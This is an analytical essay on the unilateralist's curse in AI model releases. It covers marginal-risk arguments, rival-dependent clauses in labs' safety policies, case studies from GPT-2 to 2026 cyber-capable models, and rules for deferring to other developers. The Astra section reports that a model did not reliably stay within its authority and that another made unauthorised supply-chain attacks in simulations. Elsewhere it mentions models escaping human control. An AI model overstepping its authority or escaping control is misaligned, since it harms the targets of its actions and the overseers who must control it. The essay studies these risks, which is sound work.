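A cascade is fragile because so little information supports it. Suppose a long line of developers has published, and then someone releases a test result that is unfavourable and as reliable as one private impression. A developer whose own impression is also unfavourable should now put the probability that publication is good at 36% and stop copying. With normally distributed errors, a sufficiently extreme private estimate can also end the cascade.

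Developers can therefore reduce the danger by publishing their evidence along with their decisions. Anthropic promises to explain in its regular risk reports why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, but some of its evidence remains private. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its forecasts for future models, but the forecasts were among the material it did not allow an outside evaluator to disclose, so rivals cannot check the conclusion before copying it.

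Later developers can learn from what happens after a release, but at first they learn little. If a release is harmless, six months will certainly pass without a catastrophe, but if it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of that is still about 95%. A developer that initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise its confidence that the release is harmless only from 50% to 51% after six months without a catastrophe.

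### The "already out there" argument

After a release, a second developer may argue that its own model will make little difference because people can already get a similar one. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what is already available from others. The argument is sound when the second model has the same dangerous abilities as the first, reaches the same people, and has safeguards at least as strong, and when nobody can withdraw the first model. For example, a second copy of a file that anyone can download adds almost no risk.

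These conditions are strict. A developer can withdraw a model offered through an interface, but published weights can't be recalled. If a developer had published the weights of a comparable model in early June 2026 because customers could already use Claude Fable 5, that model would have remained available after Anthropic disabled Fable 5 later that month. A cheaper model, or one that runs on ordinary computers, may also reach people whom the first did not. Some risks don't depend on users. If each of two models has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 4%, even if their abilities are similar.

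The argument also has to apply to benefits. Suppose the first release has benefits of 2 and harms of 3, so V* = −1. If these are 90% of the benefits and harms that both releases together would produce, the second release adds benefits of about 0.2 and harms of about 0.3. Its value is about −0.1, so it is still a mistake, but a much smaller one.

The second release is worthwhile only if the first has already caused a larger share of the total harm than of the total benefit. If 90% of the harm has happened but only half of the benefit, the second release adds 1 of benefit and 0.3 of harm, for a net value of +0.7. This might be true if every likely attacker already has the first model but many hospitals and schools cannot use it. But if the first developer offered its model to defenders through a well-guarded interface, it may have delivered most of the benefit and much less of the harm. If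 90% of the benefit and half of the harm have already happened, publishing an unguarded equivalent adds 0.2 of benefit and 1.5 of harm, for a net value of −1.3, which is worse than the original release.

### Clauses that depend on a rival's conduct

Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added the clause mentioned in the last section to its Preparedness Framework, which defines its danger thresholds and the safeguards they require. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more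 protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

The framework may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still using the framework to rate a new model.

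Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks also took other developers' actions into account. Google DeepMind's framework said that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model could fall outside it if a rival's model already made the same scenario possible.

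Anthropic makes conditional promises to be stricter, whereas OpenAI sets a strict rule with an exception. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

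Two promises in the policy would require Anthropic to delay development or deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
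- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying until it can.

Suppose four competitors can make that argument and a fifth cannot. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the fifth competitor's weakness. The least careful competitor thus determines whether Anthropic is bound to delay, much as the most optimistic developer decides for everyone in the curse. Anthropic worried that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if careful companies paused alone, but this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy. The policy also says that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April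 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as it did in November.

The promises also depend on facts that are hard to establish. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. It is also hard to judge whether a company has crossed the threshold, even with inside information. The non-profit evaluator METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have to make the same judgment about its competitors with much less information.

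Anthropic makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on the argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

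Under its clause, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. If several companies had clauses like this, a single mistaken judgment would be enough for one of them to relax its safeguards. That company's next release might then meet the condition in another company's clause.

### How small additions add up

Even when each developer is right that its own step adds little risk, the total can be large. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each release adds an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. If every developer considers 1% too little to matter, all 24 releases go ahead and the total risk is about 21%. A society willing to accept 5% would have passed its limit at the sixth release. The total would be lower if the models mostly duplicated one another, but a developer that considers only the risk it adds has no reason to check whether they do.

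The baseline for comparison can also shift with every step. Suppose each developer accepts safeguards that let through 10% more dangerous requests than the last developer's, reasoning that 10% hardly changes the overall danger. After eight such steps, the safeguards let through more than twice as many as at the start. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective prevents this slide if the comparison is with the weakest rival, but it still allows OpenAI's safeguards to fall almost to that rival's level. If every company had the same clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

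Marginal analysis is least reliable when rivals respond to one another. Anthropic defines it as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But risk that a rival adds in response to a developer's release is avoidable, because the developer could withhold the release. Suppose company A's release would add one percentage point of risk directly and four more by leading company B to relax its safeguards. If A treats B's weaker safeguards as fixed, it counts only one of the five points. B can make the same mistake about A. Each may then relax its safeguards because it expects the other to, although each would have kept them if it had been sure the other would.

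## Cases in which one AI developer did what others had held back

A release is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse if other developers could have made it but held back because they thought it would do harm, the developer that went ahead expected less harm than they did, and the release did more harm than good. The cases people usually cite meet only some of these conditions. GPT-2 is the best documented, because Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with many of the people who made the decisions.

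### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and published a much smaller one, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published larger versions in stages that year, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November.

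Many others could have published first. The training text came from public web pages, and Shevlane puts the cost of the computing power at $25,000 to $50,000. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It said these conversations were difficult because they involved talking candidly about unreleased work and it was unclear whom to approach in each organisation.

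The table shows what seven groups with GPT-2-like models did, mostly according to Shevlane.

| Group | What it did with its largest model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Withheld it and published a smaller version | Respect for OpenAI, though it thought people overrated the fake-news risk |
| Hugging Face | Promised to publish nothing bigger than OpenAI had | Thought it unfair to go first, and expected OpenAI to publish soon |
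| NVIDIA | Published the code but not the weights | Fear of bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Sent it to researchers who asked, then published it in September | The lead author was not worried but did not want to "rub people the wrong way" |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | Announced a release, then cancelled it | Did not want to undermine a norm of caution |
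| Two students at Brown University | Published it in August | Thought copying was easy and the model would help people counter machine-written text |
| Salesforce | Published it in September | Wanted others to be able to check and defend, and thought voluntary moratoriums inadequate |

Under the model, if five developers judge a step independently and only one goes ahead, the four refusals are strong evidence against the step. That pattern is about 150 times as likely when V* = −1 as when V* = +1. The refusals over GPT-2 deserve much less weight, because several of the groups that held back did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous. AI21 and the lead author at the University of Washington were about as relaxed about it as the students at Brown. The main difference was that they were less willing to go against OpenAI, which means they had a different threshold, not a different estimate.

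Shevlane thinks company structure explains part of this. A company can review and block its researchers' papers before publication, and it has a reputation to protect. Universities have little such power. In 2020, 54% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference had only academic authors, and the conference's papers came from nearly 500 organisations. A plan that relied on everyone's restraint was therefore most likely to fail among people whom no employer supervised.

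The two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy on 22 August 2019. It was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the largest version OpenAI had released by then. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argues that withholding a model makes sense only if it is hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had just shown that GPT-2 was not. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for countering text written by such models. Their reasoning is close to the "already out there" argument, except that an equivalent model was easy to make but not yet available for download.

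Google gave the students free computing power, which they valued at $500,000. Most of it went on experiments that proved unnecessary, and they estimated the cost of one training run at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted people to publish work that showed off its AI chips, and that it had asked the students to release the model quietly. Google's commercial interest thus enabled two people with no commercial motive to act. The students had emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team.

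In September, Salesforce published a slightly larger model, and the University of Washington group released its largest model, reasoning that several comparable models were already public. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, saying it was keeping to its original plan although larger models had come out since August. One of its employees told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because malicious people had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a similar model.

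The students' release probably did not do more harm than good. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Survey respondents rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no sign that anyone was doing so on a large scale.

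Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, later compared such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about the future but wrong about the timing. Willison (2024) quotes the comparison in *GPT-2 five years later* and notes that training a model of GPT-2's class then cost about $20. On this evidence, OpenAI probably overestimated the direct danger. The case has the structure of a unilateralist situation but probably lacks the bad outcome that would make it a curse.

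### Connor Leahy's change of mind

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using computing power from Google that he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was withholding the model out of corporate greed.

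OpenAI arranged a call the next day. Clark described how governments might use such a model for disinformation, and Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris thought that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he worried that a public breach of OpenAI's plan would make it harder to establish habits of caution before somebody built a truly dangerous system. Leahy reversed his decision at once.

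His estimate of what people would do with the model had hardly changed. He had left the effect on other researchers out of his estimate of the release's true value, and Shlegeris pointed this out. An actor who reasoned alone, assuming that their own choice would decide the outcome, might not have found that mistake, because it concerned which consequences to count rather than how many rivals had held back.

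Leahy's restraint also prevented little. His copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes him at length, and two months after his decision the Brown students published a working copy. The post praises him for inviting objections as a way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. A commenter suspects that the respect of well-known researchers influenced him and that the copy's poor quality made publishing it less attractive. Leahy had stated his plan and asked for arguments before he knew of either, which counts in his favour.

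### Image generators in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and gradually admitted users from a waiting list. It gave danger to the public as a reason for limiting access. In May Google described a similar system, Imagen, but released neither the code nor a public demo because of the risk of misuse.

Stability AI, a much smaller company, did what they had avoided and published the weights of its own model, Stable Diffusion, in August. It had planned to offer access through its own computers before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Because the company already planned to publish them, the leak affected the timing more than the outcome. But it does show that more people may be able to take a step than there are developers,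 since anyone with a copy of the file can publish it.

Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued in public that a handful of companies should not control such powerful technology. His argument was partly about consequences and partly about values, since he gave more weight to open access than OpenAI or Google did. He also had a commercial reason, because a small company without an established product could gain far more attention from an open release than Google could. Investors put about $100 million into Stability two months after the release. Outsiders cannot tell what the company would have decided without that commercial prospect.

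The release of Stable Diffusion was irreversible. People could run the model on a home computer and remove its content filter, and some used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Artists, researchers and small businesses also gained a free tool that they could adapt. It's hard to say whether V* was negative, because weighing these harms against the benefits requires a value judgment on which the companies themselves differed. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 at the end of September and credited better safeguards. There is no good evidence of how much Stable Diffusion influenced the decision.

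Of the cases here, this one most resembles the curse in that the action could not be undone and in the reasons others gave for holding back. It differs from the curse in the motives of the company that acted.

### ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. By then, Google had been holding back a chatbot for almost three years. Its researchers described the model, which had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on social media conversations, in January 2020. They declined to release it while they worked on safety and bias, and wrote that they might make it available within months, according to Shevlane. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier in 2022 and was using it for safety research instead of offering it to customers.

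Google held back partly out of concern for the public, but also to protect its reputation. In December 2022 its managers told staff that the company had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google's restraint was therefore weaker evidence of danger than that of Anthropic, a small company that gave up a chance to become well known because it wanted to avoid speeding up the development of more capable AI.

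OpenAI had less to lose than Google. It described ChatGPT as a research preview that would help it learn from users, and customers could already pay to use similar OpenAI models through an API. The company may therefore have seen the release as a small addition to what was available, and it could have withdrawn the service at any time.

OpenAI's rivals reacted to ChatGPT within months. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Neither company could have learned much about the long-term effects of chatbots so quickly, but their competitive positions had changed. The case is mainly an example of racing. People who disagree about AI risk still dispute whether faster development was harmful overall.

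### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and made it available to only about 40 organisations. These included the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for securing important software, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills.

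The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target.

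OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and gave GPT-5.5's figure as 3 in 10. The table also includes results for a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

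| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network, 32 steps | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | none | 3 of 10 | none |

Ten attempts each are too few to compare two models reliably. If two equally capable models finished nine of twenty attempts between them, a given one would account for six or more of the nine nearly one time in five. But other tests also favour Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen measures of hacking skill and finds that the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos, and Epoch AI thinks this is why some people believed the two models were equal.

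A developer exactly on Epoch AI's trend would match Mythos Preview in about November 2026, within the range that Anthropic had predicted. That date is imprecise because the 90% interval for Mythos's lead runs from 3 to 13 months. On CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's older Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. So in April OpenAI may have been the only rival able to choose whether to release a comparable model, although others may have had stronger private models.

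OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". On 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, only to vetted specialists who defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a person familiar with that version who called its abilities roughly equal to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Both companies therefore kept the least restricted form of their hacking models from the public, but they differed over whether a nearly as capable model could safely be sold to the public with filters.

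The reason for that difference is less clear. Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" a few days before, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits TechCrunch for the quotation. If he meant it, OpenAI judged the danger lower than Anthropic did. But he was speaking about a competitor, and OpenAI was about to restrict its own most permissive model in a similar way. OpenAI may also have had more confidence in its filters, or wanted the customers that Anthropic was turning away.

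GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence for the claim, which Epoch AI attributes to sceptics, that Mythos would not have either, because GPT-5.5 was less capable and had filters. A better objection is that part of Mythos's ability may already have been available. Epoch AI found Mythos far ahead in writing programs that exploit flaws, but was unsure how far ahead it was in finding them. When Mythos examined curl, software that experts had already checked very thoroughly, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Withholding Mythos would hinder criminals looking for flaws less than those trying to exploit them.

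By late April the White House was also involved in the decision and had urged Anthropic not to broaden access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

An unrestricted release of a model that can hack as well as Mythos would be a much clearer test of the curse. Moonshot AI's release of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a case, but the model's general ability score doesn't measure how well it can hack.

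### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. On the same day, AISI published results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

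One or more of the leading models that companies released in November, including OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Astra, may be as capable as the model OpenAI shelved, but outsiders have no good way to compare them with a model they couldn't use.

The comparison would also have to cover more than capability. OpenAI held back because of a fault in one model's behavior, and no rival could release that model. If another company published an equally capable system that kept within its limits, OpenAI's reason would not apply to it. By contrast, every developer that reaches the same level of a dangerous skill can make it available. OpenAI's restraint therefore did not depend on what rivals did in the way that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos did. OpenAI lost some time in the market, but it prevented whatever harm that model would have caused, provided that GPT-6.2 has fixed the problem.

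### Steps that nobody took

A collection like this favours releases, because decisions not to release are usually not public. In the model, five independent developers take 58% of steps with V* = −1, but a historian who could find only the releases would conclude that groups always take such steps.

Some cases in which developers held back are partly documented, though they rarely appear in discussions of the curse. Shevlane reports that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly decided not to publish certain models, and that he could not get interviews with the people responsible. In 2019 Facebook withheld the code for Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. Leahy's reversal is well known only because he had announced his plan to publish before he changed his mind.

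The record also omits harmful steps that companies take in private, such as using an unsafe model internally, so it is not biased in only one direction. Public cases usually don't show why people acted, either. Shevlane's interviews made it possible to separate estimates from thresholds for GPT-2, but most of the evidence about motives in the later cases comes from companies' own accounts of their decisions.

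No case fits the pure model in every respect. GPT-2 comes closest in the number of independent groups that could act, and Stable Diffusion comes closest in the reasons others gave for holding back. The table shows how well each case fits.

| Case | Could others have done it? | Why others held back | Why the actor went ahead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown students' GPT-2 copy, 2019 | Yes, more than five groups | Risk for OpenAI; often deference or publicity for the rest | Thought copying easy and the model useful for defence | Right structure, but little sign of harm |
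| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Yes, at least OpenAI and Google | Fear of misuse | Belief in open access, and commercial gain | Partly the curse, partly values and the market |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes, Google and Anthropic | Safety, reputation, and fear of speeding up AI | Feedback from users, and little to lose | Mainly the start of a race |
| GPT-5.5 after Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, Anthropic; perhaps no one else | Hacking ability | More confidence in filters, lower estimate of danger, or sales | Not the same step, since the public version had filters |
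| Leahy's GPT-2 copy, 2019 | Yes | He held back to protect a norm of caution | He did not go ahead | Restraint after persuasion, but his copy was weak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not that model | OpenAI held back over the model's behaviour | Nobody released it | Restraint that rivals could not undo |

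## Deferring to the judgment of other developers

Several groups that copied GPT-2 in 2019 did not think it very dangerous, but they kept their copies private because they did not want to go against OpenAI. Bostrom and colleagues think that people in a unilateralist situation should generally show some restraint of this kind. Under their *principle of conformity*, anyone acting "out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of taking or blocking a step alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse".

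*Ex ante* means before anyone knows how the step will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone in a group follows it, the curse should no longer lead the group to take too many steps or too few. The principle therefore does not forbid acting alone, but it calls for more restraint when more actors could take the step. It applies to someone who alone opposes a step as well as to someone who alone favors it.

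### Three ways to follow the principle

Bostrom and colleagues describe three models for following the principle. In the *collective deliberation model*, the actors share their data and reasoning and try to agree. This is the best option when it works, but it takes time and money, and the actors may not know that the others exist. Sharing information can also be the action in dispute. For example, a developer that wants to show its rivals how well a model writes attack programs may have to give them some of the programs. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts and discussing them at length.

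In the *meta-rationality model*, each actor adjusts its belief because others, who are as likely to be right, believe something else. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that this can remove disagreement. His theorem concerns two rational people who start from the same prior and revise it by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on), those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence.

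For example, two developers, A and B, both start out thinking a model is 50% likely to be dangerous. Each runs a private test that is right 80% of the time. A's test indicates danger, so A's probability rises to 80%. B's test indicates safety, so B's falls to 20%. When they share these probabilities, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, and both developers return to 50% without showing each other their tests.

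Now suppose that B started at 10% because it expects new technology to be safe. Its own test lowers its estimate to about 3%. If the developers exchange figures and also know each other's starting points, the test results cancel out again, but A returns to 50% and B to 10%. If both would publish a model with up to a 20% chance of being dangerous, B publishes and A does not. Neither has any more evidence to share.

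Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, which they cite as an attempt by the economist Robin Hanson to weaken the assumption, ties differences in priors to disagreement about where the priors came from. AI developers probably have such disagreements, since each can attribute the others' priors to temperament, to the people they hire or to what they sell. The experts on AI risk who worked together for months and hardly converged also behaved more like people with different priors than like people who lacked one another's evidence.

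The theorem also works only if developers report their estimates honestly. A developer that wants its rivals to hold back has a reason to overstate its fears, and one that wants to publish has a reason to understate them. A developer can avoid this problem by raising its threshold for acting without consulting anyone, as an earlier section described, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation this requires.

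Under the *moral deference model*, an actor doesn't have to change its opinion of a step, but it lets the group decide whether to take it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They compare it with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz thought that the normal reason to accept someone's authority is that you are more likely to do what you ought to do by following their directions than by relying on your own judgment. A developer can believe that the others are wrong this time and still accept that a group whose members defer will make fewer mistakes over many decisions.

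### Rules for deferring

Bostrom and colleagues' simplest rule is that the tallest person able to act decides for everybody. Height has nothing to do with judgment, so the group is no more biased towards action than a single member. In the model, four actors who follow this rule do exactly as well as one actor alone. That is better than if each acted whenever their own estimate of the action's value was positive, but worse than if all of them used the correct threshold. The rule needs no communication or calculation, but it gives no protection if the tallest person is biased, and Bostrom and colleagues think people would be very unlikely to accept it.

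A rule that lets one developer decide for the others works only if that developer is chosen arbitrarily. Hugging Face did something similar when it promised not to publish any model larger than those OpenAI had published, which left the decision to whichever developer got there first. In 2019 that developer happened to be worried about the risks. But a company that thinks the risks are small is likely to invest earlier, so letting the first developer decide would often leave the decision to an optimist.

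Another rule is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Some people worried that the methods published in two studies, one in 2001 on a modified mousepox virus and one in 2002 on making poliovirus from chemicals, could help make biological weapons. Although no law required it, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice. According to the 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues, the procedure was used again for two studies that showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

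AI has fewer institutions of this kind. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in August 2026 that the company's independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them. Such a board can restrain an over-optimistic manager at Meta. But if five companies each had a board, the most optimistic of the five would still decide for everyone. Countries with different laws face the same problem.

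Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines. The scientists worked by consensus, but Bostrom and colleagues also propose a majority vote among those able to take the step, with everyone promoting the vote, deferring to the result and encouraging others to do so. A later section compares how well votes perform.

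Under their last rule, which requires no meeting, an actor should take the step if and only if it judges that a majority of those able to take it would vote in favour. The table shows how much the accuracy of that judgment matters for five independent developers considering a step with V* = −1.

| How the developers decide | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% |
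| An arbitrary member decides | 16% |
| Each imagines a vote and assumes that the others share its view | 58% |
| Each imagines a vote, and its guess at the middle estimate is halfway between its own estimate and the real one | 20% |
| Each imagines a vote and guesses the middle estimate correctly | 3% |

People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so the fourth row is probably more realistic than the last. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help even then, provided the most optimistic actors realise they are optimists.

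### Imagining the vote on an open-weight release

Suppose a developer with a model close to the frontier wants to publish its weights and follows this last rule. The voters are the organisations that could publish weights of comparable capability. The opening section's table of nine developers, with SpaceX and Reflection added, is a reasonable first list. The developer should then remove any company whose models lack the skill that makes publication dangerous, and add any company that has a private model with that skill, if it can find out.

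A developer then has to guess how the others would vote, and public statements are a poor guide. In July 2026 the success of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, led to talk of restrictions in Washington. In response, 25 companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

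The letter is about policy, not any particular model, so a developer would be wrong to read it as a large majority in favour of releasing its own model. Its signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" while acknowledging that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". Google and OpenAI signed it while keeping most of their own models closed, so a company can oppose a ban and still think that a given model should stay private. Anthropic did not sign, but that doesn't mean it would oppose every release. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says he never advocated a ban. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests, so his vote on a given model would presumably depend on the results.

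Decisions about particular models are better evidence of how a developer would vote. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI might therefore approve a release that adds little to what is already public, but this doesn't show how it would vote on a model well ahead of the others. A developer's position can also change within months, so its past decisions may be out of date. Meta declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark earlier in 2026, citing safety, but in August it promised to publish a version of the model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*.

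The developer may also think that some voters are biased. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose business if equivalent weights were free. On the other side, according to NDTV's opinion article *The Great AI Rift*, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs Meta little and undercuts rivals that charge. On 22 November, Yann LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control", as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports. Amodei had already denied in July that he wanted to protect his business.

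Leaving out a supposedly biased voter can decide the result. Suppose six developers could publish. One wants to, and it expects one other to approve, two to refuse, and each of the remaining two to have an even chance of approving. It needs four votes out of six, so both uncertain voters would have to approve. The chance of that is 25% if they decide independently, so under the rule the developer should hold back. If it leaves out one of the likely refusers as biased, it needs three votes out of five, so only one uncertain voter has to approve. The chance of that is 75%, so under the rule it should now publish.

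A developer should therefore be strict with itself about whose judgment it excludes. Believing that a rival is mistaken is no reason to exclude it, because deferring is meant to guard against the developer's own mistakes. Believing that the rival is protecting its sales is a better reason, because the principle assumes that everyone wants the common good. But then the developer should also exclude itself if it would gain customers or prestige by publishing. Votes against a company's own interest, such as a refusal on safety grounds by a company that normally publishes its model weights, should count the most.

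### Who should have a vote

One advantage of a vote among those able to act is that they are often fairly easy to identify. As noted earlier, its main defect is that it leaves out organisations that never built the technology because they feared it. Bostrom and colleagues consider two ways of widening the vote. One is to include everyone competent to evaluate the step, which in AI would bring in university researchers and independent testers. The other is to include everyone the step would affect. The case for this is moral as well as practical, since they would bear the consequences.

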